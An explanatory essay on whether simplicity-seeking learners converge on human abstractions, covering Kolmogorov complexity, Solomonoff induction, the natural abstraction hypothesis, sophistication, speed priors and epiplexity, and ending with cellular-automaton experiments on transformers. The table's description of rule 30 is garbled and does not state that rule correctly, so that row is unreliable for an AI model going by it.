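# Do simplicity-seeking learners discover the same abstractions humans use?

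## What would it mean for a learner to find the abstractions people use?

A simplicity-seeking learner is a predictor that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Its designer may have built in this preference as an explicit prior, or training may have produced it, as seems to happen with neural networks. People also make predictions, using high-level variables such as temperature, trees and other people. These abstractions leave out nearly everything about the underlying matter but still support good predictions. Nobody has settled whether a simplicity-seeking learner would find the same abstractions or different ones that predict equally well but that no person would recognise. Stating the question precisely requires some definitions.

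### Short descriptions

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer (a machine that can run any program). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers that are each a thousand digits long. One consists entirely of 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other has random digits, and no program that prints it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full.

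The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. A universal computer U can run programs written for another machine V if an interpreter for V precedes them, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The constant becomes negligible as strings get longer. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for a given string, a suitable choice of machines can make the gap arbitrarily large, so the programming language can still decide which of two rival descriptions is shorter.

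Ray Solomonoff, who arrived at this measure independently of Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s, wanted it for prediction. Solomonoff induction does not bet everything on the shortest program. It keeps every program whose output matches the data so far, and gives each program p the weight 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

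The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added to the end. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

Most useful hypotheses don't fix the data exactly and only give probabilities for it. A two-part code handles these. It first states a hypothesis H, at a cost of L(H) bits, and then spells out whatever H leaves open, at a cost of −log P(x|H) bits (with logarithms to base 2). The total is

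L(H) − log P(x|H).

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 throws. Listing the throws one by one takes 1,000 bits. Stating the structure, "heads 90% of the time", takes perhaps ten bits. Listing the throws then takes only about 469 more bits, which describe the noise, because under that hypothesis each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.3.

A bound that Sterkenburg proves connects the two ideas. A predictor's loss, in bits, is −log of the probability it gave to what then happened. The total loss of a mixture never exceeds the loss of any hypothesis in it by more than −log of that hypothesis's weight. If each hypothesis H has weight 2^−L(H), the upper limit on the mixture's loss is exactly the two-part code length, so the mixture predicts at least as well as the best two-part code. This guarantee covers only predictions, not which variables the best hypotheses contain.

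It also belongs to a machine that nobody can build, because Solomonoff induction is not computable. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Since Solomonoff's mixture can, it isn't computable. A computer can approach its probabilities in the limit, but there is no guarantee that each estimate is better than the one before.

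Every real learner is therefore at best an approximation of the ideal, and Sterkenburg doubts that calling it one tells us much. Any computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and any computable predictor counts as an approximation relative to some contrived universal machine. A measured bias can be informative, however. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who sampled random parameters for a fully connected neural network and recorded which Boolean functions (rules that turn a string of bits into a yes or no) it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as two to the minus its description length under a standard compression algorithm. The network is therefore biased toward functions that are simple by that compressor's measure, but the experiment doesn't show what the network represents while computing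 them.

### A box of gas

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with a position and a velocity. A person who wants to know whether its container will burst reads a thermometer instead of tracking each molecule. The step from molecular states to temperature is a coarse-graining, a many-to-one map from detailed states to high-level states.

Two quantities from information theory describe what such a map keeps and loses. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an uncertain value. When all states are equally likely, it is the logarithm of the number of states. Nearly all the entropy of the molecules remains after the temperature is known. Mutual information is the number of bits that learning one thing saves in describing another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Temperature has no mutual information with the position of any single molecule, but it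 has a great deal with what a pressure gauge on the wall will read in an hour.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gives a physical reason for summarizing a gas by its temperature rather than by some other coarse-graining. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer's error grows exponentially until the only initial knowledge still useful is of the conserved quantities, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. After a short time, the best available prediction is the standard statistical distribution given those three numbers. In a sealed, rigid box of ideal gas, the number of molecules and the volume are fixed, and energy and temperature each determine the other, so temperature is the only number an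 observer needs to track. Wentworth stresses that this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

The argument is convincing for a gas that has had time to settle. Before then, the boundary between information that helps prediction and information that doesn't is less clear. One reader of an earlier Wentworth post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, remarked that checking the box for wind currents would still add a little predictive power, which suggests diminishing returns rather than the sharp cut-off of the ideal case.

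For an observer who sees only gauge readings, temperature is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a learner's model that the learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The bias of the coin was another example. Two equally good predictors can use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin with two agents that agree on every prediction about an environment but have different latents in their models, and look for conditions that guarantee a translation between those latents. Without such a condition, the agents' agreement on predictions is no evidence that they share the same concepts.

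### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Gas is easy to summarize. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most of the world also has low-dimensional summaries, and that many kinds of mind, including human ones, will converge on using them. Wentworth's 2019 essay *What is Abstraction?* had already used the phrase "natural abstractions" for large sets of questions about a system that all need roughly the same information to answer. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives a sharper criterion, which is to keep the information that is relevant to things far away and discard the rest. For example, the presence of a tree makes plenty of difference on the other side of a field, but the exact arrangement of molecules in its trunk makes no predictable difference there, because noise in the air between wipes it out.

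In 2021 Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* and split it into claims about three separate things:

- For most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- A wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.
- Those summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.

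The motive was to specify human values to a machine. People care about trees, cars and one another, and hardly at all about quantum states, so anyone specifying those values needs to know whether the machine represents the same objects. Wentworth expected theorems to establish much of the claim about convergence, and treated the other two claims as empirical. They can be tested by running a detailed low-level simulation, computing what information survives at a distance, and checking whether there is little of it and whether people recognise it. Convergence can be tested by training a predictor in an environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then searching the predictor's internals for those abstractions.

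Even if the world has excellent summaries, different learners might not agree on them. A spinning gear, for example, has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T. One learner might store ω and T, while another stores two blends, say ω + T and ω − T in some choice of units. The blends carry the same information and support the same predictions, but engineers have no name for either. Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, use blends of this kind to show that the hypothesis needs the further assumption that the abstractions learners actually use form a roughly discrete set.

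Wentworth's case for discreteness comes from how people learn words. One person can work out what another means by "snow" from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if countless slightly different meanings were equally possible. This is decent evidence about people, who share a brain design and much of an upbringing. It is weaker evidence about other learners, and some cases don't fit well even among people. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* described traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by tracking a third "reference" island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. They had extreme difficulty understanding Western bird's-eye maps, and Western anthropologists had similar trouble with the reference island. Both methods work for navigation. Another commenter proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one, and the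 navigators are evidence for the first and against the second.

Even if learners converged on the same abstractions, those might not be the ones people use. Advanced AI systems might all settle on natural abstractions that people have never formed, and Lang, Jenner and Chan say the hypothesis has to rule this out separately. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, and people today may lack some other concept. A summary can also be tiny compared with the system it describes and still be too large for a person to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the distribution of DNA sequences across similar trees, which gives a good deal of information about trees far away. People may also have concepts that other learners would not find. A concept like justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history, so learners without those instincts might never arrive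 at it, even if they converged on "tree".

Agreement between learners is weaker evidence of structure in the world than it seems. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, compares abstractions to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which came to look alike under similar pressures despite very different ancestors. Similar networks that learn from similar photographs may agree for similar reasons, and the agreement may vanish when the architecture or the training changes. A match between two networks therefore supports convergence among learners of roughly that kind, but it takes further evidence to show that the shared abstraction comes from the world itself. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* says that research starting from minds is much less advanced than research starting from physical systems.

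### Three strengths of "having" an abstraction

Suppose someone opens up a trained model and asks whether temperature is in there. The answer depends on how much "in there" demands.

In the weakest sense, a model has an abstraction if a short function can decode it from the model's internal state. Without the limit on length, any model that contained the information would qualify. Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains the trees, just as the real forest does, and predicts everything about them, but identifying one would still require a complicated specification of which arrangements of molecules count as a tree. In trained networks, the function is often very short and reads only the activity of one neuron or the activation along one direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives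 the classic example of such a direction, in which the step from "queen" to "king" runs roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man".

By this standard, a molecular simulation of a gas has temperature, because a one-line formula gives the average kinetic energy, but the simulated forest does not have trees. The standard seems too weak, because the gas program doesn't store a temperature or use one in its update rules, and the formula that computes it is applied from outside. A stronger standard would require a distinct internal variable. A model that stores the energy, the number of molecules and the volume as three numbers, and calculates the pressure from them, meets it. A decoder can succeed on both gas models, so evidence that a model meets the stronger standard has to come from how its own parts are organised.

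Even a distinct variable can have no effect on a model's output. The most demanding standard is that the model relies on the abstraction when it generalises, which can be tested by altering the variable and checking whether predictions change as they should on cases unlike the training data. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) comes close to this for grammatical number, the singular or plural that a verb has to match. Vision-language models learned new nouns from images alone, then handled agreement for them much as they did for nouns learned from text. The internal subspaces that causally support agreement for familiar nouns also supported it for the new ones. This is good evidence that these models rely on a general category of number, but it covers only one, fairly clear-cut category.

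An image classifier can fall short of this standard and still largely agree with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that a change people can barely see is enough to make a standard classifier label the apple a toaster, so whatever the classifier relies on matches the human concept on ordinary photographs but not on slightly altered ones. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once, and the alterations that still fooled them began to make sense to people. An alteration that changed the label from cloud to mountain, for example, added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud look like snow. Both kinds of classifier learned from ordinary images, and testing them only on ordinary photographs would have revealed little of the difference.

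## Would the shortest program simulate physics or describe everyday objects?

The classifier that mistakes an apple for a toaster had limited size and training, and either might explain why its concept of an apple differs from a person's. Solomonoff induction has no such limits and penalizes programs only for their length. If human abstractions are the shortest way to describe the world, this learner should end up using them, but there is a simple argument that it wouldn't.

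### Laws, a starting state and an address

The known laws of physics fit on a few pages. A program could contain those laws, a description of the state in which the universe began, and an address that locates the observer's data inside the simulated world. As the program runs, stars and planets form, life evolves, and eventually somebody points a camera at a tree. The program then outputs the camera's signal. Its length is roughly

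K(laws) + K(starting state) + K(address).

This sum doesn't include definitions of "tree" or "person", because the simulation doesn't need them. Simulated trees and people reflect simulated light into the camera either way, so adding the definitions would lengthen the program without correcting any pixels. The simulation would take too long to run on any real computer, but Solomonoff induction ignores running time.

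The address takes surprisingly few bits. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) calculate how many are needed to specify a moment in time. The universe is less than 2^203 Planck times old (a Planck time is about 5 × 10^−44 seconds), so 203 bits can specify any moment so far, and 16 more mark where the number ends. The same arithmetic gives a little over 220 bits for each spatial coordinate, so specifying any point in the observable universe and its history takes under 900 bits. The program also needs a rule for finding the voltages in the camera's cable and converting them into pixel values. A concept such as "camera" might help state that rule, though a rule for following one small patch of matter could be just as short.

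### The bits in an hour of video

Suppose a black-and-white camera films a tree for an hour at 30 frames a second, with a million pixels per frame and eight bits per pixel. The raw recording takes 864 billion bits. Suppose also that two bits per pixel are noise that no model of the scene predicts. A model built from branches, wind and daylight might take ten million bits (a little over a megabyte), and the physical laws, starting state and address might take 100,000. These sizes are guesses, and only their rough scale matters.

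| Description of the recording | Bits for the model | Bits for the remaining detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel | almost none | 864 billion | 864 billion |
| Everyday objects plus noise | 10 million | 216 billion | 216.01 billion |
| Physics with an exact, simple start | 100,000 | none | 100,000 |
| Physics with random detail | 100,000 | 216 billion | 216.0001 billion |

The 100,000-bit program exists only if the noise also follows from simple laws and a simple initial state. Quantum measurements seem to rule that out, because their outcomes look random. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, and the underlying law is deterministic. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argued on such grounds that the universe as a whole may contain almost no information,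 and that most of what seems to be there comes from our viewpoint. But the program has to output one observer's data, and specifying that observer's branch takes about as many bits as listing the outcomes, so the program would still need the 216 billion bits.

When both programs include random detail, the physics program is only 0.005% shorter than the object program. But Solomonoff's weights depend on the difference in bits, and the physics program is 9.9 million bits shorter, so it gets 2^9,900,000 times the weight.

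The table doesn't show how Solomonoff induction handles random detail. Commenters on the essay *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* noted that a deterministic program must grow with every random bit it reproduces, while a program that only gives probabilities can stay short. One of them suggested treating a physical theory as the opening segment that many programs share, which turns the random bits after it into observations. On this view, details that never reach the camera don't reduce the theory's total weight. If k of the random bits don't affect the recording, 2^k programs produce the same output. Each is k bits longer than a program without those bits, so their weights add up to the weight of that one shorter program.

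The comparison may still overstate the physics program's ten-million-bit advantage. Evolution could have gone differently, so the bark and leaves of trees on Earth are partly accidental. If random events determined the course of evolution, the physics program needs extra bits to specify that course, which reduces its advantage.

### Are histories with many levels simpler?

Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2025 that high-level structure does shorten descriptions. Two variables X and Y that share information take fewer bits to describe together than separately:

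H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y),

where H is entropy and I is mutual information. Ten thousand leaves that turn yellow in the same week share a great deal, so a description can state the season once and add a small correction for each leaf. Cells do the same for molecules, organisms for cells and populations for organisms, each level compressing the one below. Abstractions sometimes break, as when a government falls or the orbits in a star system shift. Each break costs extra bits, but an abstraction that holds for long enough in between still pays for itself. A history without stable levels would wander at random on the large scale, and every turn would need bits of its own. Ruthenis concludes that a preference for short descriptions favours histories with many levels, and that the shortest description of our own history should have a well-organised structure too.

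A commenter objected that this fails if the lowest-level laws are very simple. Those laws and a starting state already generate every leaf. The leaves share information, but the physics program never described them separately, so it contains no repetition to remove. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* gives an example with two cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. The simpler one predicts whether neighbouring regions of the more complicated one will have the same density of black cells. This exact high-level law is useful to anyone who can't run the complicated grid, but a learner that already has the complicated rule and the starting pattern saves no bits by adding the law.

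Ruthenis first answered that later structure might help to compress the starting state, then conceded that this was not enough. One simple moment anywhere in the history is sufficient, and every other moment can be a mess at no extra cost. A theorem of Ebtekar and Hutter makes the objection exact. For any reversible, deterministic law f that a computer can run, and any state x,

|K(f(x)) − K(x)| ≤ K(f), up to a constant.

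If f runs the laws of physics for t steps, K(f) is at most about the length of the laws plus 219 bits for t. So the complete state of a forest is hardly more complex than the state it came from. A description in terms of trunks and leaves could be at most about 2K(f) bits shorter than one that specifies the earlier state and runs the laws.

### A fair coin from a deterministic law

Ruthenis's better reply is that classical physics describes a state with real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, and a finite program can't list them all. In a chaotic system, predicting further ahead takes more of those digits.

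The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, is the simplest case. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" deletes the digit that crosses the point. Starting from 0.1011 (0.6875 in decimal), the map gives 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1. The first digit after the point is 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. An observer who sees only that digit at each step records 1, 0, 1, 1, which are the digits of the starting point in order.

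If somebody picks the starting point uniformly at random, each binary digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the others are, so the readings look like fair coin flips even though the law is deterministic. Predicting n readings takes n binary digits of the starting point, or n bits. A person who knows the starting point to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, can predict 20 readings perfectly but can only guess the next one. Some starting points take fewer bits to describe. One third, for example, is 0.010101… in binary, and a tiny program can print all its digits. Such starting points are rare because there are few short programs. For any n, fewer than one in a million strings of n binary digits can be described in fewer than n − 20 bits.

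The doubling map destroys a digit at each step, but the fundamental laws of physics seem to be reversible. Ruthenis later cited a paper that addresses this difference, and the details in Ruthenis's summary match Ebtekar and Hutter's paper. Their model, a simplified multibaker map, has a visible state x and a row of hidden digits that extends endlessly in both directions. Each step shifts the row by one place, then applies a fixed, reversible rule to x and the digit now at a set position. For instance, x might be a point on a ring, which the rule moves left if the digit is 0 and right if it is 1, leaving the digit unchanged. Reversing the steps recovers every earlier state, and the only randomness is in the initial digits.

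Yet an observer who sees only x sees a random walk. This is a Markov process, meaning that once the present visible state is known, earlier ones don't help predict the future. With other rules, the construction reproduces a wide class of Markov processes. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, had obtained a similar result for grids of cells, whose reversible rules look random to an observer who sees only the large scale. These are toy systems, and Ebtekar and Hutter call it an open problem which coarse-grainings of realistic systems behave approximately this way.

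The construction partly addresses the commenter's point. If the starting digits have no pattern, the large-scale history needs new bits as it goes along. But high-level concepts don't let a program specify those outcomes in fewer bits. Suppose the coarse-grained laws give a history x the probability P(x), so specifying its random outcomes takes −log P(x) bits. By a standard result that Ebtekar and Hutter use, the chance that any other description, even one with full use of the laws, is more than k bits shorter is less than 2^−k. A vocabulary that includes trees would therefore save more than 20 bits in fewer than one in a million histories. Choosing where in the history to look loosens this limit, but only by about the number of bits needed to specify the location. The accidents of evolution therefore don't give the object program an advantage, because it has to encode them too.

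Ruthenis's conclusion follows only if something favours structured histories beyond what the laws already make likely. Ruthenis supposes this, imagining a process that selects simple histories from all the mathematically possible ones, but treats the idea more as an aid to intuition than as literal truth. The commenter replied that if whole histories were selected for simplicity, it would be surprising that the fundamental laws are as simple as they are.

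Ruthenis also argues, more persuasively, that an agent is much smaller than its world, so it can survive only where rough summaries work. This is a reason to expect useful abstractions in any world with agents in it. But it gives an unlimited learner outside that world no reason to use them, and, as another commenter pointed out, the patterns an agent exploits might be very different from the ones humans use.

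### Short in which language?

All these lengths assume a programming language. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes any length by at most the length of an interpreter. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately bad case, an interpreter of 12 gibibytes, or about 100 billion bits, which is far larger than any they know of. That is less than 10^−12 joules per kelvin of entropy, which is negligible in physics. But it is ten thousand times the size of the object model in the camera example, so it could affect which concepts the shortest program uses. Even an ordinary interpreter of a megabyte or so would be about as long as that model.

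Suppose two learners use different languages, and the longer of the two interpreters between them has c bits. A hypothesis's length can differ by up to c bits between the languages, so the difference in length between two hypotheses can change by up to 2c bits. If one hypothesis predicts better by d bits per observation, it makes up a deficit of 2c bits after 2c/d observations. If both predict equally well, the deficit never shrinks. This happens with the spinning gear and its two blended variables. In a language that takes the blends as basic quantities, they remain the shorter choice whatever we measure about the gear.

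Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version. Given any finite data and any ranking of a finite set of hypotheses that fit it, some universal language produces that ranking, because its designer can assign the shortest strings to any hypotheses. Simplicity can't pick out the right language either, because every language is the simplest by its own standard, under which all the others need an interpreter. Ebtekar and Hutter hope that physics can help with the choice. A computer with a small control head can't contain arbitrary hidden data in its design, so the laws of nature may favour some languages over others. Ebtekar and Hutter leave a rigorous argument to future work.

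If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of any two ideal Solomonoff mixtures converge with probability one, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. This is the usual defence of Solomonoff induction. But as Sterkenburg notes, Neth showed in 2023 that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to uncomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every approximation has sequences it cannot learn, and these can differ between approximations. One approximation may then rule out a sequence that another can learn, and more shared evidence can push the two towards complete disagreement. Requiring all approximations to fail on the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would build in an assumption about the world, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

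Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is what makes the ideal reliable. The guarantee comes from giving some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and mathematicians can define the same family of mixtures without weighting programs by their length. Every predictor also favours short descriptions in some code, because anyone can build a code that gives short strings to whatever the predictor assigns high probability. Calling a real learner simplicity-seeking therefore conveys little unless we specify the code. With finite data, two learners with different codes may make much the same predictions wherever data are plentiful, but we have reason to expect them to share variables only if both codes give those variables short descriptions.

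### Concepts that appear only when the program runs

Even if we settled on a language, we would still have to decide where in the shortest program to look for a concept. The physics program produces trees without storing anything about them. Like the simulated forest in *Alignment By Default*, it fails even the weakest standard for having the abstraction, because no short function identifies the trees.

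Reading the program's text wouldn't help much either. A shortest program is itself incompressible, so its text looks like random bits. If a much shorter program could print it, that program plus an instruction to run its output would reproduce the data in fewer bits, and the original wouldn't be the shortest. The program could contain a subroutine for trees that it calls a million times, but no pattern in the text would show where it is.

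The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring what such a program leaves implicit by an object's logical depth, which is the running time of the fastest program among those nearly as short as the shortest that produce it. As Ebtekar and Hutter explain, Bennett proved that depth can grow only slowly, so deep objects such as genomes come only from long histories. A short program for a forest has to simulate billions of years of evolution before it produces the first tree. A learner that must predict the next frame before it arrives can't run that simulation in time, so it may have to store what it needs to know about trees.

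## How does a learner decide which detail to treat as random?

A learner that can't store every leaf in a forest has to keep some of the forest's regularities and discard the rest. Finding the shortest two-part code separates the two as a by-product, but where the line between structure and noise falls depends on how much computing the learner can do.

### The simplest set that fits

The coin that landed heads 900 times in 1,000 throws produced a record x. A hypothesis about x can be a set S of sequences that includes x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of S takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of sequences in S.

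| Set | Bits for the set | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 1,000 throws | almost none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences with exactly 900 heads | about 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Only the sequence x | about 474 | 0 | 474 |

If the throws have no other pattern, no description of x is much shorter than 474 bits. Describing x as a member of the set of sequences with 900 heads takes about that many bits, but so does describing it as the only member of its own set, which treats every random detail as structure. To avoid this, a learner can choose the simplest set that gives a description of about this length. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls the shortest program for that set the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic of x.

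The term "sufficient statistic" comes from statistics, where it means a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the distribution that produced them. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi give the example of measurements from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The mean of the sample is a minimal sufficient statistic. The mean of the even-numbered measurements together with the mean of the odd-numbered ones is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal, because it also records how the two means differ, which is irrelevant to the curve.

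The chosen set should also contain x as a typical member. In their survey *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) measure typicality by the randomness deficiency, log |S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given S. At most one member in 2^c has a deficiency above c. Among all sequences of 1,000 throws, x has a deficiency of more than 500 bits, and a fair coin would almost never produce a sequence with a deficiency that high. Among the sequences with 900 heads, the deficiency of x is close to zero.

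Sophistication is the complexity of the simplest set in which x is a typical member:

soph(x) = min K(S), over the sets S in which x has a deficiency of at most c,

where c is a small allowance. The record of coin throws has a sophistication of about ten bits. A thousand 9s and a thousand random digits both have almost none, although their Kolmogorov complexities differ enormously. Sophistication therefore seems to measure the structure a learner should keep. It can be unstable, though. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, note that for some strings a slightly larger c makes it fall from nearly the length of the string to almost nothing.

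### With unlimited time, forests are unsophisticated

Aaronson and colleagues wanted to measure how complicated a cup of coffee looks while cream mixes into it. The separate layers at the start and the uniform mixture at the end are easy to describe, but the tendrils in between are not. Sophistication doesn't measure this rise and fall, because it stays low throughout.

Their argument applies to any n-bit string x output by a short program with some random steps. Let S be the set of all outputs about as probable as x. Describing S takes only the program and O(log n) more bits, and x is almost certainly typical of S. Anything produced by simple laws, a simple start and random events therefore has low sophistication. In the camera's recording of a tree, for example, the structure would be the laws, the starting state and the address, and the noise would be the random outcomes, with no description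 of branches in either.

Some data that look like noise would also count as simple. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long output that looks random. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. If such a program is 10,000 bits long and stretches a 256-bit seed into a billion bits, the output has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 10,256 bits. Its simplest typical set is the set of all the generator's possible outputs, so the structure is the generator and the noise is only the seed. Kolmogorov complexity does not include the time needed to find the seed, which might mean trying 2^256 possibilities, more than any computer could finish.

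Chaotic motion from a starting point with a short description is also simple, however erratic the path looks, because a program with unlimited time can carry as many digits as the calculation needs. In the doubling map with a random starting point, only the digits of that point count as noise.

Aaronson and colleagues instead measured the compressed size of a blurred picture of the coffee. It rose and fell as expected in simulations where the particles interacted. But someone has to choose the blur, and if the choice suits human eyes, the result might depend more on human vision than on the coffee. They also suggested that sophistication might still work if computing time were limited, because the argument that it stays low would then fail.

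### Charging for time

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed the speed prior, which takes computation time into account, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Under this prior, the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute is inversely proportional to t. Time is measured by running all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight.

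Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p,x), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p,x) is the time p takes to output x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Filan and colleagues proved that this variant predicts almost as well as Solomonoff induction when a computer can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, the variant is computable, although their method takes doubly exponential time.

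This penalty for computation steps may be too small to make a learner abstract. A simulation that takes 10^200 steps adds only 664 bits, while the physics program in the camera example was 9.9 million bits shorter than the program that described everyday objects, so the learner would still strongly prefer the physics program. Quantum mechanics could reverse the result, because known methods for simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. The penalty in bits would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of particles, and a description in terms of branches and leaves would need far fewer bits in total.

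### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, impose a fixed time limit instead. They show that simply adding the limit to the definition of sophistication fails. Sophistication allows only models that always halt, because otherwise a universal interpreter could serve as the model for every string, and the whole description would count as noise. With a time limit, an interpreter with a built-in clock always halts, so the same tiny model works for every string. Pseudorandom output would also still count as simple, because a program that already contains the seed runs quickly, even though finding the seed is slow.

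Their solution is to describe a random variable X instead of a single string. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability P(x) of any string x and can also draw samples from the same distribution. Let P* be the qualifying program that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The epiplexity of X is the length of this program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The remaining bits, H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)], are its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what the learner has to treat as random.

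A pseudorandom generator now produces noise. The program P* can't contain the seed, because X averages over all seeds. Suppose a generator G stretches k random bits into n bits, where n is at most a fixed power of k. Let ε(k) be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the output from truly random bits. For a secure generator, ε(k) shrinks faster than one over any power of k. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for learners limited to polynomial time,

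n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G) ≤ n + c, and S(G) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a constant. The time-bounded entropy is nearly as high as it can be, and the epiplexity is nearly constant.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test. Suppose a model gives some strings at least 2^t times the probability they would have under fair coin flips. Probabilities add up to one, so at most a fraction 2^−t of all strings can receive that much. If the generator's outputs were among these strings noticeably more often than random strings are, checking for them would distinguish the generator from a random source, which its security rules out. On average, a model can therefore save hardly more than one bit. The theorem assumes that the generator is secure even against tests that get extra advice for each input length. Such generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.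 Most of modern cryptography depends on the existence of one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

Computation can create randomness for an observer with limited computing time. Ebtekar and Hutter proved that running a simple reversible law hardly changes the complexity of a state. But for a time-limited observer, a short deterministic program can turn k bits of entropy into nearly n bits, where n is larger than k.

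Proving that computing can create structure is harder. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that some sequence of random variables on n bits has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. This is a weak guarantee, since the logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The proof uses pairs (x, F(x)), where F is a pseudorandom function with a secret key of m bits. A model that stores the key predicts the second half of each pair perfectly. A counting argument shows that, for at least one key, every program of up to log m bits does worse. The argument doesn't identify that key, and it leaves open whether a program longer than log m bits but much shorter than m bits could do as well as the model that stores the key.

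### Measuring structure in trained networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues searched among transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. They measured how many bits it takes to reproduce a network's training rather than the size of its weights, which can be far larger than the amount it has learned. A teacher network learns from the real data and generates artificial data to train a student network. At each step, encoding the artificial data takes a number of bits roughly equal to the divergence between the two networks' predictions. The total over all steps is the length of a program that recreates the student.

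A cruder method measures the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when a network keeps improving for a long time. The estimates are usually several times higher than those from the teacher-student method, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

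Finzi and colleagues applied the teacher-student method to elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. They ran each automaton for 1,000 steps before taking a starting row, to remove the early, less interesting behaviour. Transformers with between one and nine layers then received a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The test set had 100 million tokens.

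| Rule | A cell's next colour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's | Low | Low | Quickly reached the best possible predictions |
| 30 | Black if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both | Maximal | Almost none | Made no progress |
| 54 | Changes if at least one neighbour is black | Medium | High | Improved slowly and kept improving |

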